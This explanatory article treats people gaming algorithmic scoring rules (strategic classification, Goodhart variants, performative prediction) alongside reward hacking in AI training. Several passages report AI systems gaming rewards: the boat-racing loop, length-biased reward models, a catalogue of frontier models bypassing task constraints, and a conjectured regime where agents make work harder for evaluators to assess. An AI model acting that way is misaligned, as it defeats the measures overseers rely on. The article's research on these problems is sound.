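# People gaming algorithmic decision systems, and what it teaches about reward hacking

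## Scored people, rewarded models and the problem they share

Lenders, employers, schools and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a school place or a benefit. Some people who know something about such a model change the information it uses. Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*. AI developers face a related problem, which they call *reward hacking*, when they train a model on a numerical reward and it learns to raise the number without doing the work the number was supposed to measure.

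*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple example of the human case. Children who grow up among many books tend to do well at school, so a school that selects pupils with machine learning would have reason to count the books in each applicant's home. But books are fairly cheap, so parents who learn that the number matters can fill an attic with books nobody reads. The model will then score their child higher, although nothing about the child has changed.

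The statistical pattern behind the example is strong. Evans, Kelley and colleagues (2010), in *Family scholarly culture and educational success*, analysed surveys of more than 70,000 people in 27 nations, which asked roughly how many books were in the respondent's childhood home. People from homes with many books had three more years of schooling than people from homes with none, even after the researchers allowed for the parents' education, occupation and class. The researchers treat the count as a sign of a household where people read and talk about what they read, rather than crediting the books alone. In Australia, where they had data on both, owning books and reading them correlated at 0.64. They also see the low price of books as an advantage of the measure, because it means a home library reflects a family's tastes more than its income. That reasoning is sound for a survey, in which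 respondents had nothing to gain from their answers. If an admissions office used the count, the low price would be a weakness, because a family with no taste for reading could buy the same number of books in an afternoon.

### The basic terms

The *designer* is whoever writes the scoring rule, such as a school, a lender or an employer. The *subject* is a person whom the rule scores and who can respond to it. A *feature* is a recorded fact about the subject, such as the number of books at home. The *decision rule* is the function that turns a subject's features into a score or a decision. The *target* is what the designer wants to know or obtain, such as success in class for a school or repayment for a lender. Designers can seldom observe the target when they make a decision, so they rely on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for it. The book count and the score that the school computes from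 it are both proxies for later success in class.

Buying unread books is *gaming*, a response that raises the score and leaves the target unchanged. If the parents instead read to their child, and the child does better at school as a result, they have raised the target itself, which is *improvement*. Gaming need not involve fraud. Hardt and colleagues use the word for methods that break no rule but still give someone an unintended advantage. Gaming usually has a cost. The cost to the subject of changing a feature is the *manipulation cost*, which Hardt and colleagues include in a formal game between the designer and the subject.

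The problem for machine learning is its basic assumption that the cases a model is used on follow the same distribution as its training data. The survey respondents' parents didn't have an admissions model in mind when they bought their books. Parents who know about the model buy books for a different reason, so the old correlation no longer holds for them.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

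Economists had a name for this problem well before computer scientists took it up. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used the best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". ("Target" there means something that people aim at, which is a proxy in the vocabulary above.) Goodhart later applied the idea to prediction models. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses a model that a statistician fits to clean data and then applies to people who manipulate their features at a known cost. The school and the parents are one example of this situation.

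Goodhart's law covers several failures with different causes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They use "regulator" to mean whoever acts on the measure, which in lending is the lender.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Imagine a lender that ranks applicants by last year's income, because people who usually earn well tend to repay. The top of the list will include some who merely had one unusually good year. Manheim and Garrabrant write the simplest case as

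M = G + noise,

where M is the measure and G is the goal. Suppose that usual income and yearly luck are independent, that both follow bell curves of equal spread, and that luck averages out to zero. An applicant whose income last year was $20,000 above the average will then, on average, have a usual income only $10,000 above it. A lender that knows the size of the noise can correct its forecasts accordingly, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat for that reason. The correction makes the forecast honest but leaves the lender just as unable to tell the lucky applicants from the steady ones.

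In *extremal* Goodhart, selecting for high values of the proxy leads to cases where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Suppose the lender's past customers had between one and five credit accounts, and those with more accounts repaid more reliably. A rule that extrapolates this trend will give its best score to an applicant with thirty accounts, who may well be using one card to pay off another. The rule can fail here without anyone cheating, because the lender's records contained no one with that many accounts.

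*Causal* Goodhart happens when the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A lender might notice that customers with savings accounts repay more reliably, and so open an account with a token deposit for every applicant. Savings accounts had predicted repayment because careful people tended to open them. The new accounts don't make any applicant more careful, and once everyone has one, the lender can no longer use them to predict who will repay.

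If applicants hear that the lender looks for a savings account and open one a week before they apply, the failure is *adversarial*, meaning that an agent with its own goals causes the collapse. The parents with the attic are another example. Manheim and Garrabrant single out cases in which the regulator created the motive by attaching an incentive to the measure. They call these cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. A lender that counts savings accounts also offers a reward, and applicants may have had no other reason to open one.

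These variants often occur together, and how much they matter depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard, and over how many options, someone or something searches for a higher score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that the law is more likely to hold when the tails are long, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible. A lender would face a long tail if a few applicants with excellent-looking files had hidden debts many times their income. The harder it selected for excellent-looking files, the more of those applicants it would approve.

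### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a computer system takes actions and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the system's way of choosing actions, called its *policy*, towards behaviour that earns more reward. Developers cannot compute most of what they want from a language model, such as a truthful and helpful answer, so they train on a proxy they can compute. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common sources of this proxy. Developers may train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers by predicting which ones human raters would prefer. They may use an AI judge instead of human raters. For mathematics and programming, they can use an automatic checker, such as a set of tests that a program must pass.

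Informally, reward hacking happens when an AI system raises its measured reward in ways that fail or harm the intended goal. In one well-known case, a system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a more everyday case. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper set aside adversarial cases, in which a model actively manipulates the proxy it is scored on, because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to do this. That reason does not extend to current models, since *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) cites a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR of 103 unprompted cases in which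 frontier models bypassed or ignored a task's constraints.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under the proxy, and J₂(π) the total it can expect under the true reward, the one that captures what the designer wants. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

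J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is unhackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot and an owner who cares equally about a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen. A reward that counts only the attic is a hackable proxy, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, while the owner values those results at 1 and 2. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen but is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. Small changes in what the owner wants can make an unhackable reward hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is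 worth 3 instead, that reward is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

The robot either cleans a room or leaves it, so it has only eight policies. For the set of all policies, including those that act at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. The proof is short if the system can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow either its best or its worst policy to the end. Adjusting the weight produces every level of reward between worst and best. Any other policy π therefore earns the same proxy reward as one such mixture and the same true reward as another, possibly identical, mixture. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them earns more than π on one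 reward and less on the other, which is the reversal in the definition. Avoiding this reversal requires the two mixtures to be the same for every π, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

By this standard almost any proxy in practical use is hackable, so the definition is of limited help to a designer who has to choose one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, regard it as too restrictive. They also point out that lowering the true reward is not enough to count as reward hacking, because optimising the exact opposite of the true reward would lower it too, and nobody would call the opposite a proxy. Their own definition starts from a base policy, which represents some ordinary way of behaving. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs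 when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In their traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the automated cars drive much as people do. A policy trained to maximise speed broke that correlation and produced longer commutes than the human-like driving had. Their definition therefore depends on whether optimising a proxy has made matters worse, whereas Skalse and colleagues' depends on whether the proxy could ever mislead.

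### The two cases side by side

| | People whom a model scores | A model that learns from a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the measure | A lender, employer, school or agency | An AI developer, often with the help of human raters, an AI judge or an automatic checker |
| Who optimises it | Many separate people, each for their own benefit | A training process that adjusts the model |
| What can change | The features that people are able to alter, and sometimes the conduct behind them | The model's behaviour, which in some settings extends to the tests and logs that produce the score |
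| Who pays for the change | The subject, in money, time or effort | The developer pays for the computing; the model faces only the charges that the developer adds, such as a KL penalty |
| How the designer finds out | Later outcomes, such as missed repayments, and checks on what people report | Monitoring during training, safeguards during use and audits afterwards |

The *KL penalty* discourages a model from moving away from its starting behaviour during training. Wang and colleagues describe training on a reward model as maximising the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures that movement, where β is a weight the developer chooses. A loan applicant also weighs a better score against the cost of getting it, but that cost depends mostly on the applicant's circumstances and the price of the things the lender counts.

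In lending or admissions, people optimise against a model, while in AI training the model does the optimising, against a measure that people wrote. The designer is in the same position in both cases, having published or built a proxy that the people or the model search for ways to raise.

Researchers already draw on both literatures. Skalse and colleagues list, alongside the boat race, universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective and improve their ratings. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025), on models that many separate data holders train together, discusses reward hacking and strategic classification together as metric gaming. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) borrows its terms from social science. In its "Goodhart regime", an AI agent shifts effort towards whatever the evaluation covers but doesn't interfere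 with the evaluation. Its "Campbell regime" is named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned that people will corrupt an indicator that carries weight in decisions. In this regime, the agent produces work that is harder for the evaluator to assess. The paper's account of how capable agents move from the Goodhart regime to the Campbell regime is a conjecture. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) takes hypotheses from criminology about when and why models cheat, and notes that using these theories does not mean calling machines offenders.

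## How people respond to a known scoring rule

Hardt and colleagues describe the school and the book-buying parents as players in a game with two moves. The designer moves first and publishes a decision rule f, which accepts some sets of features and rejects the others. A subject whose features are x then decides which features x′ to present, knowing that the change will cost c(x, x′). The subject's *best response* is the x′ that maximises

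f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) stands for what the resulting decision is worth to the subject. Someone whom the rule already accepts does best to change nothing, and so does someone who would have to pay more than acceptance is worth.

The designer expects this and chooses f accordingly. A decision counts as correct if the verdict on x′ matches the one the subject deserved based on x, their features before responding. Economists call this setup a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds.

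Judging a scoring rule on people's original features assumes that every response to the rule is gaming, which changes what the designer sees but not who is qualified. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that most of the literature makes this assumption. Such models leave out the pupil who studies harder because of an admissions test and improves as a result. Modeling that kind of improvement requires a causal account.

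### One cut-off and two groups

Imagine a lender that decides by credit score, and suppose that applicants who really stand at 600 or above are qualified. A loan is worth 1 to every applicant. Raising the score by one point, without becoming any likelier to repay, costs 0.1. No applicant will therefore buy more than ten points. Assume also that an applicant who would exactly break even goes ahead. (Hardt and colleagues assume the opposite, which matters only for people exactly on the line. They also count acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so their subjects will pay up to 2.)

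If the lender sets the cut-off at 600, everyone from 590 upwards gets a loan, because the unqualified applicants between 590 and 600 buy the points they lack. The lender can fix this by raising the cut-off to 610. Only applicants who start at 600 or above can reach it, so the lender again approves exactly the people it wants. But an applicant at 603, who was already qualified, now has to spend 0.7 on seven points that have no bearing on repayment.

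A second group of applicants must spend 0.2 on each point, perhaps because they have less spare cash or know fewer people who understand credit scores. They can raise their scores by only five points.

| Cut-off | Lowest original score that gets a loan, first group | Lowest original score that gets a loan, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 590 | 595 |
| 605 | 595 | 600 |
| 610 | 600 | 605 |

The cut-off of 610, which worked perfectly for the first group, shuts out qualified members of the second group whose real scores are between 600 and 605. A cut-off of 605 would treat the second group correctly but would let in unqualified members of the first. Any cut-off between 605 and 610 would make some of both mistakes. The lender could use a separate cut-off for each group, but it would then reject some applicants while approving others who show the same score.

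Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study this situation in general in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. They find that when one group finds the rule harder to game, the rule that is best for the designer wrongly excludes some members of that group and wrongly admits some members of the other. Both errors can occur even when the two groups are equally likely to repay.

### Who pays for accuracy

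Podimata (2025), in a survey of the field, asks what the consequences for society are even when a designer does manage to make a rule robust. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, answer that the institution gains at the expense of the people it classifies. Their measure of that expense is the *social burden*, the average cost that a qualified person would have to pay for the rule to accept them:

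B₊(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1, given y = 1 ],

where y = 1 means that the person is qualified.

Suppose the scores of qualified applicants are spread evenly between 600 and 700. With a cut-off of 600, the burden is zero. With a cut-off of 610, a tenth of the first group's qualified members need extra points, which cost them 0.5 on average, so the burden is 0.05. The second group's burden is 0.10.

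The burden counts the cost of getting in whether or not people incur it. This is part of why Milli and colleagues prefer it to a measure of subjects' utility, which has to assume that people respond optimally. The burden also has an advantage over measuring what people spend. In the lending example, the second group's qualified members spend only 0.025 each on average, half as much as the first group's, because those between 600 and 605 give up. A lender that looked at spending alone would wrongly conclude that its rule was easier on the second group.

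Tightening a rule can never lower the burden, because a stricter rule accepts fewer sets of features, so the easiest way to be approved can only stay the same or become harder. However, the burden added by a given gain in accuracy varies. If unqualified applicants are also evenly spread, moving the cut-off from 600 to 605 removes half of the mistaken approvals in the first group, while the burden rises only to 0.0125, a quarter of what it is at 610. Removing the last few mistakes adds the most to the burden on qualified applicants.

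### When the designer's problem is easy and when it is hard

The lender could repair its rule by changing a single number. Whether other designers can do the same depends on the structure of the costs. Hardt and colleagues call a cost function *separable* if it has the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)},

so that the price of a change is the difference between a value attached to where the subject ends up and a value attached to where the subject began. Buying books fits this form. A family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books, and a family that gets rid of books pays nothing.

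Separable costs make the designer's search much simpler. For any decision rule, let m be the lowest cost among the sets of features it accepts. Subjects who don't find it worthwhile to reach m won't find it worthwhile to reach anything else the rule accepts, so the rule admits everyone whose starting value c₁(x) is higher than m minus the value of acceptance. A simpler rule, which accepts all features with a cost of m or above, would admit exactly the same people. The designer therefore only has to consider these simpler rules and find the best m. The algorithm takes a sample of people whose correct classification is known, works out who would get in at each possible threshold, counts the errors and keeps the threshold with the fewest.

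Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, this method comes arbitrarily close to the best result any rule could achieve against subjects who best-respond. It runs quickly even if the true pattern of who is qualified is too complicated for any fast algorithm to learn, because gaming wipes out the detail that a more complicated rule would have used. A stronger version of the theorem covers a school that collects one set of data and reuses it, first to predict academic success and later to find good basketball players. But the guarantee is only relative to the best available rule. If the features that are hard to change have little to do with the target, even the best threshold may be hardly better than treating everyone alike.

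Not all cost functions are separable, but any cost function on a finite population can be written as the minimum of several separable ones. The algorithm extends to that case, though its running time grows exponentially with the number of separable functions. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that getting very close to the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This holds even if the designer knows the correct decision for every person. It also holds if the costs behave like distances, meaning that they are the same in both directions and an indirect route never has a lower total cost than the direct one.

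The proof builds a population in which every change costs either 1.5 or 2.5 and acceptance is worth 2, so each subject would make some changes to get accepted but not others. The designer would like to accept the features that the qualified people already have, but a large crowd of unqualified people could copy them. To let the qualified people in, the designer must instead accept other features that they can adopt, but a few unqualified people can adopt each of those too. Choosing which of these features to accept so that as few unqualified people as possible get through is as hard as 3SAT, a standard problem about whether a logical formula can be made true. The theorem concerns a margin of error that shrinks as the population grows, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within, say, one percentage point of the best result.

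Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam, using 7,076 short tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people recommend places. Half the tips were spam, and the method used 15 of the 60 available features. The cost of changing a spam message is mostly lost revenue. A spammer can add words freely, but removing the malicious link defeats the message's purpose. They therefore made changing the number of links ten times as costly as changing the number of words, though they conceded that the exact values were rather arbitrary.

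To test how much a wrong guess about costs would matter, they trained their algorithm on one set of costs and had simulated spammers respond to another. The second set added random noise and a term that made the costs no longer separable. With even a small amount of gaming, the algorithm was still more accurate than a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming. A hybrid of the two often did better still. The experiment is good evidence that the method tolerates mistaken costs, but because a computer calculated the spammers' best responses, it can't show how the method would perform against spammers who don't respond optimally.

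### When the designer doesn't know what people can reach

The exact prices matter in the hardness proof only because they determine which changes a subject would make, and a *manipulation graph* records those changes directly. Each possible set of features is a point, and an arrow runs from x to x′ if a subject at x could profitably move to x′ to gain acceptance. In the lending example, arrows run from 603 to every score up to 613 for an applicant in the first group. A decision rule admits a subject if it accepts the subject's point or any point one arrow away from it. The graph can also describe features that have no natural distance between them, such as a certificate that only some applicants could obtain.

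More arrows give subjects more ways in, which raises the question of how much more data a designer needs in order to learn a good rule. The usual yardstick is the VC dimension d of a class of rules, the largest number of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. Suppose each subject has at most k arrows. The decision about one subject then depends on the rule's verdicts at no more than k + 1 points, and the decisions about m subjects depend on at most m(k + 1) points. By a standard result, Sauer's lemma, a class of dimension d can produce no more than about

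(e · m(k + 1) / d)^d

different patterns of verdicts on that many points. For the rules to sort the m subjects in every possible way, this number would have to be at least 2^m, and that fails once m is much larger than d log k. The data requirement therefore grows only with the logarithm of k. Subjects with a thousand possible moves call for roughly three times as many examples as subjects with ten.

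*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that essentially any class of rules a designer can learn without gaming is also learnable with it. This holds even when the designer doesn't know the manipulation graph, if the graph belongs to a known family of candidates. With N candidates, the number of patterns above grows at most N-fold, which adds a term of order log N to the amount of data needed. The designer also has to observe how people move to tell which candidate is right.

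The problem is learnable in principle, but the theorems assume data that an ordinary lender may not have. With a cut-off of 610, every member of the first group who started between 600 and 610 ends up with a score of exactly 610, and a lender that sees only the new scores can't tell them apart. If the lender assumed that raising a score costs everyone 0.1 per point, it would also reject the second group's members between 600 and 605 and never find out that they would have repaid.

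### Whether people best-respond

These results all assume that subjects know the rule, calculate correctly and act on the calculation. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) explain in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that this assumption comes from neoclassical economics and became standard in computer science, although behavioural economists have long questioned it. The assumption leads to sharp predictions. With a cut-off of 600, for example, the lender should see nobody from the first group with a score between 590 and 600.

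The assumption is more demanding when a score combines several features. If each feature stays equally hard to improve, the best response is to put all one's effort into the feature that raises the score most per unit of effort. If each feature gets harder to improve with each step, it is better to spread the effort in proportion to each feature's weight in the score divided by its difficulty. People have to notice which situation they are in as well as how much each feature counts.

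Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, gave 100 people in the United States the task of advising a relative who was applying to college and had ten hours to prepare. An AI system would score the application, and a bar chart accurately showed how much weight it gave each part. Some participants saw two parts, a résumé and a cover letter, while others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1.

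| What the participants saw | Participants | Found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts with similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts with similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts with unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts with unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

The counts somewhat exaggerate the contrast. With two similar weights, any plan that gave neither part more than six hours was a best answer, so splitting the time evenly was correct. With two unequal weights, the only best answer was eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter. But the errors were large. On average, participants with unequal weights gave the most important part 2.13 hours too few when there were two parts and 4.11 hours too few when there were four. In the version with four unequal parts, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the LinkedIn profile, although the best plan gave it none. Some participants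 also favoured the résumé only because it started from a lower score.

A survey that takes five and a half minutes differs greatly from a college application, where people spend more time and are much more motivated. But real applicants rarely get an accurate chart of the weights, so they often guess what the system rewards. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) reports on twelve experiments, with more than 13,000 participants, on how people present themselves to an AI assessor. Before the experiments, the researchers surveyed over 1,400 job applicants who had taken a game-based skills test. Those who most strongly suspected that an algorithm was involved in the hiring reported adjusting their behaviour the most.

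Applicants may also ask a chatbot what to do. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated people who follow such advice. For 1,000 profiles in each of five settings, the researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how the person should divide their effort, without showing the models the decision rule. In hiring, GPT-5's advice raised the average score by 0.312 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.273 for the theoretical best response. The advice could raise scores more because the theoretical best response weighs the gain against the effort required, while the models sometimes recommended more effort than the gain justified. In the public assistance setting, all three models advised people to lower their income, much as the theory predicts.

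The exception was lending, where the best response raised the average score by 0.095 and no chatbot raised it by more than 0.010. The lending rule rewarded people for having more real-estate loans, so the best response was to put most of the effort into getting more of them. The chatbots gave more conventional advice, such as reducing debt and earning more. They seem able to infer a sensible rule but not the quirks of a particular fitted model. They also tended to spread effort more evenly than is optimal in theory, as Ebrahimi's participants did. Xie and colleagues did not compare the chatbots with real people, so this resemblance is only suggestive.

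### What mistakes by subjects do to the designer

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that subjects who are bad at gaming a rule can help or hurt its designer. In their model, subjects misjudge how much each feature counts, so some give up although they could have succeeded, some stop short of the boundary and others do more than they need to. The designer gains if most of those who fall short are unqualified and loses if most are qualified. The designer can lose even after choosing the best rule with these biases in mind.

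The lender's cut-off of 610 shows why. It is accurate only because every qualified applicant between 600 and 610 buys the missing points. If some of them don't, perhaps because they misunderstand the score or dislike the idea, the lender rejects people it wanted. Suppose that a fraction q of applicants best-respond and the rest do nothing, that scores are evenly spread around 600, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the lender raises the cut-off by t points, where t is between 0 and 10, the number of mistakes is proportional to

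q(10 − t) + (1 − q)t = 10q + (1 − 2q)t.

The first term on the left counts unqualified applicants who get approved by gaming the rule, and the second counts qualified applicants who miss the cut-off because they don't respond. The lender should raise the cut-off by the full ten points if more than half of all applicants respond, but any increase makes the outcome worse if fewer than half do.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses *over-defence* for the harm from guarding against gaming that doesn't occur, and *under-defence* for the opposite failure, in which subjects change their features more than the designer expected. For example, an unqualified applicant at 595 would get past the cut-off of 610 if they were desperate enough to spend 1.5 on a loan worth 1.

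Lv and colleagues predict both by replacing best response with a model from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In the model, people feel losses and effort more than twice as strongly as gains. They also misjudge probabilities, so that an 80 per cent chance of acceptance may feel like 60 per cent, and have only a rough idea of where they stand. The designer then trains the decision rule on the responses the model predicts.

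In simulations with biased subjects, the new method did far better than one that assumes best response. On a set of credit-card records, for instance, it classified 82.4 per cent of people correctly, against 69.5 per cent. This was expected, because the simulated subjects had the same kinds of bias that the method assumes. Lv and colleagues also tested the method on human responses, which is more informative, using data that Ebrahimi and colleagues had collected in a hiring task and a medical task. Accuracy rose from 68.4 to 79.8 per cent in the hiring task and from 71.9 to 78.3 per cent in the medical task. In the hiring task, the average distance between people's actual and predicted positions after they moved fell by half, from 0.297 to 0.148.

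Some of that improvement may come from the model's greater flexibility, because Lv and colleagues fitted its four behavioural parameters to the same two datasets. They also cite Xie and colleagues as evidence that people depart from best response, but that study had no human participants. The direct evidence about people therefore comes from a small number of online tasks with made-up stakes.

Assuming that subjects are biased can reduce accuracy when they turn out to be good at gaming. On a set of census records, Lv and colleagues' method was 9 percentage points more accurate than the standard one against biased subjects, but 3 points less accurate against subjects who responded optimally.

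## What happens when a model is retrained on people it has changed

A lender with no theory of how applicants will respond can publish a rule, wait and refit it to the new data. Suppose the lender starts with a cut-off of 600. Many people in the first group of applicants arrive with a score of exactly 600, and nearly all of them are unqualified, because their true scores are between 590 and 600. The lender therefore raises the cut-off to 601. In the next group, nine-tenths of those at 601 are unqualified, so the cut-off rises again. When it reaches 605, half of the applicants at the cut-off are qualified. If true scores are evenly spread and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, raising it further now seems to do as much harm as good, so the lender stops. The rule still approves every unqualified applicant with a true score of 595 or more. A lender that had anticipated the response would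 have set the cut-off at 610 from the start and made no mistakes.

Retraining is the standard remedy when data change, and an AI developer who patches a reward after each exploit is doing something similar. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when retraining succeeds.

### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, such as the weights it puts on features. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of features and outcomes that the designer will meet after deploying that model. In the lending example, deploying a cut-off of 600 produces data with a crowd at 600, and deploying 601 produces data with a crowd at 601. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z, its *performative risk* is

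PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], where z comes from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. A model is *performatively optimal* if its performative risk is the lowest possible. It is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that results from its deployment. The cut-off of 605 is stable but not optimal, while 610 is both.

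A designer can check whether a model is stable by refitting it to current data and seeing whether it changes. Checking whether it is optimal is harder, because that depends on how other models would have performed on data the designer could get only by deploying them.

The single-round game between a designer and subjects is a special case, in which the subjects' best responses determine D(θ) and the designer's best rule is the performatively optimal one. But predictions can also change data without gaming. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. A high-risk prediction can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission, so the prediction turns out wrong.

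### A worked example

Suppose a designer puts a weight θ on one feature, and z is what the feature is worth to the designer in a given case. The loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −zθ + θ²/2.

The first term favours putting weight on a valuable feature, and the second is a penalty that grows with the weight. If z averages m, the best weight is m. Now suppose the average depends on the weight θ and equals 1 + eθ. A negative e means that people game the feature once it carries weight, which makes it less valuable to the designer.

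Retraining sets each new weight to the average observed under the old one:

θₜ₊₁ = 1 + eθₜ.

If e = −0.5 and the designer starts by ignoring the feature, the feature's average value is 1, so the first fitted weight is 1. Gaming then lowers the average to 0.5, and the designer cuts the weight to 0.5. This gives people less reason to game, so the average rises to 0.75. With repeated retraining, the weight settles at 1/(1 − e), or about 0.667.

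To anticipate the response instead, the designer substitutes the average into the loss:

PR(θ) = −(1 + eθ)θ + θ²/2 = −θ + (½ − e)θ².

This is lowest at θ = 1/(1 − 2e), which is 0.5. Retraining reaches that weight in its second round but then moves to a higher one, because the feature is worth 0.75 at that point, which seems to justify more weight. The data don't show that increasing the weight will make the feature less valuable.

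| | e = −0.5 | e = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from retraining | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, … | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.488, … |
| Stable weight, and its loss | 0.667, −0.222 | 0.455, −0.103 |
| Optimal weight, and its loss | 0.5, −0.250 | 0.294, −0.147 |

With e = −1.2, the swings get wider each round and retraining never settles on a weight, even though a stable weight and an optimal weight both exist. A designer who refits after each round of gaming can therefore end up with a worse rule than if they had anticipated the gaming, or with no settled rule.

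The example assumes that everyone adjusts before the next refit. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey models in which only some people respond in each round. If half of the population responds each time and e is still −1.2, the weights run 1, 0.4, 0.46, 0.454 and soon settle at 0.455. Slow adaptation can reduce the swings, but the final weight is still well above the optimum of 0.294.

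### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem relies on three constants:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can move. If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move the cases in one distribution to obtain the other.
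- The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, changes when a case changes by one unit.
- The *strong convexity* γ is the minimum curvature of the loss in θ. A high γ means that the loss forms a steep-sided valley with a clear lowest point.

The theorem states that if ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model θ_PS from any starting point θ₀. After k rounds,

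‖θₖ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

Changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature γ, its minimum then moves by at most εβ/γ. When that ratio is below 1, each refit changes the parameters less than the one before. In the worked example, β and γ are both 1 and ε is the size of e, so retraining converges at e = −0.5 but is not guaranteed to at e = −1.2. At e = −0.5 the gap halves each round, so after ten rounds less than a thousandth of the original gap is left.

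Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ for some positive ε. Each refit treats y as fixed, so the loss is a straight line in θ and its minimum is at one end of the range. If the current θ is positive, the best refit is −1, and if it is negative, the best refit is 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

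The theorem also doesn't cover the lender's cut-off rule, because a count of mistakes is not a smooth, curved loss. This is why the lender could have more than one stable cut-off, though it might also have none. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title as the original paper, report that stable points disappear in the standard model if some fraction of people don't respond strategically. Qualified applicants who buy no points remain just below the cut-off. A lender that could see they were qualified would lower the cut-off to admit them, which would let the gamers back in.

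Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a setting closer to real lending. They took credit records for 18,357 people and simulated applicants who could change three of the ten features, including the number of open credit lines. The model settled within a few rounds of retraining when the features were hard to change and diverged when they were easy to change. The simulated applicants followed a formula that the researchers chose, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often real lenders are in either situation.

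### How bad a stable model can be

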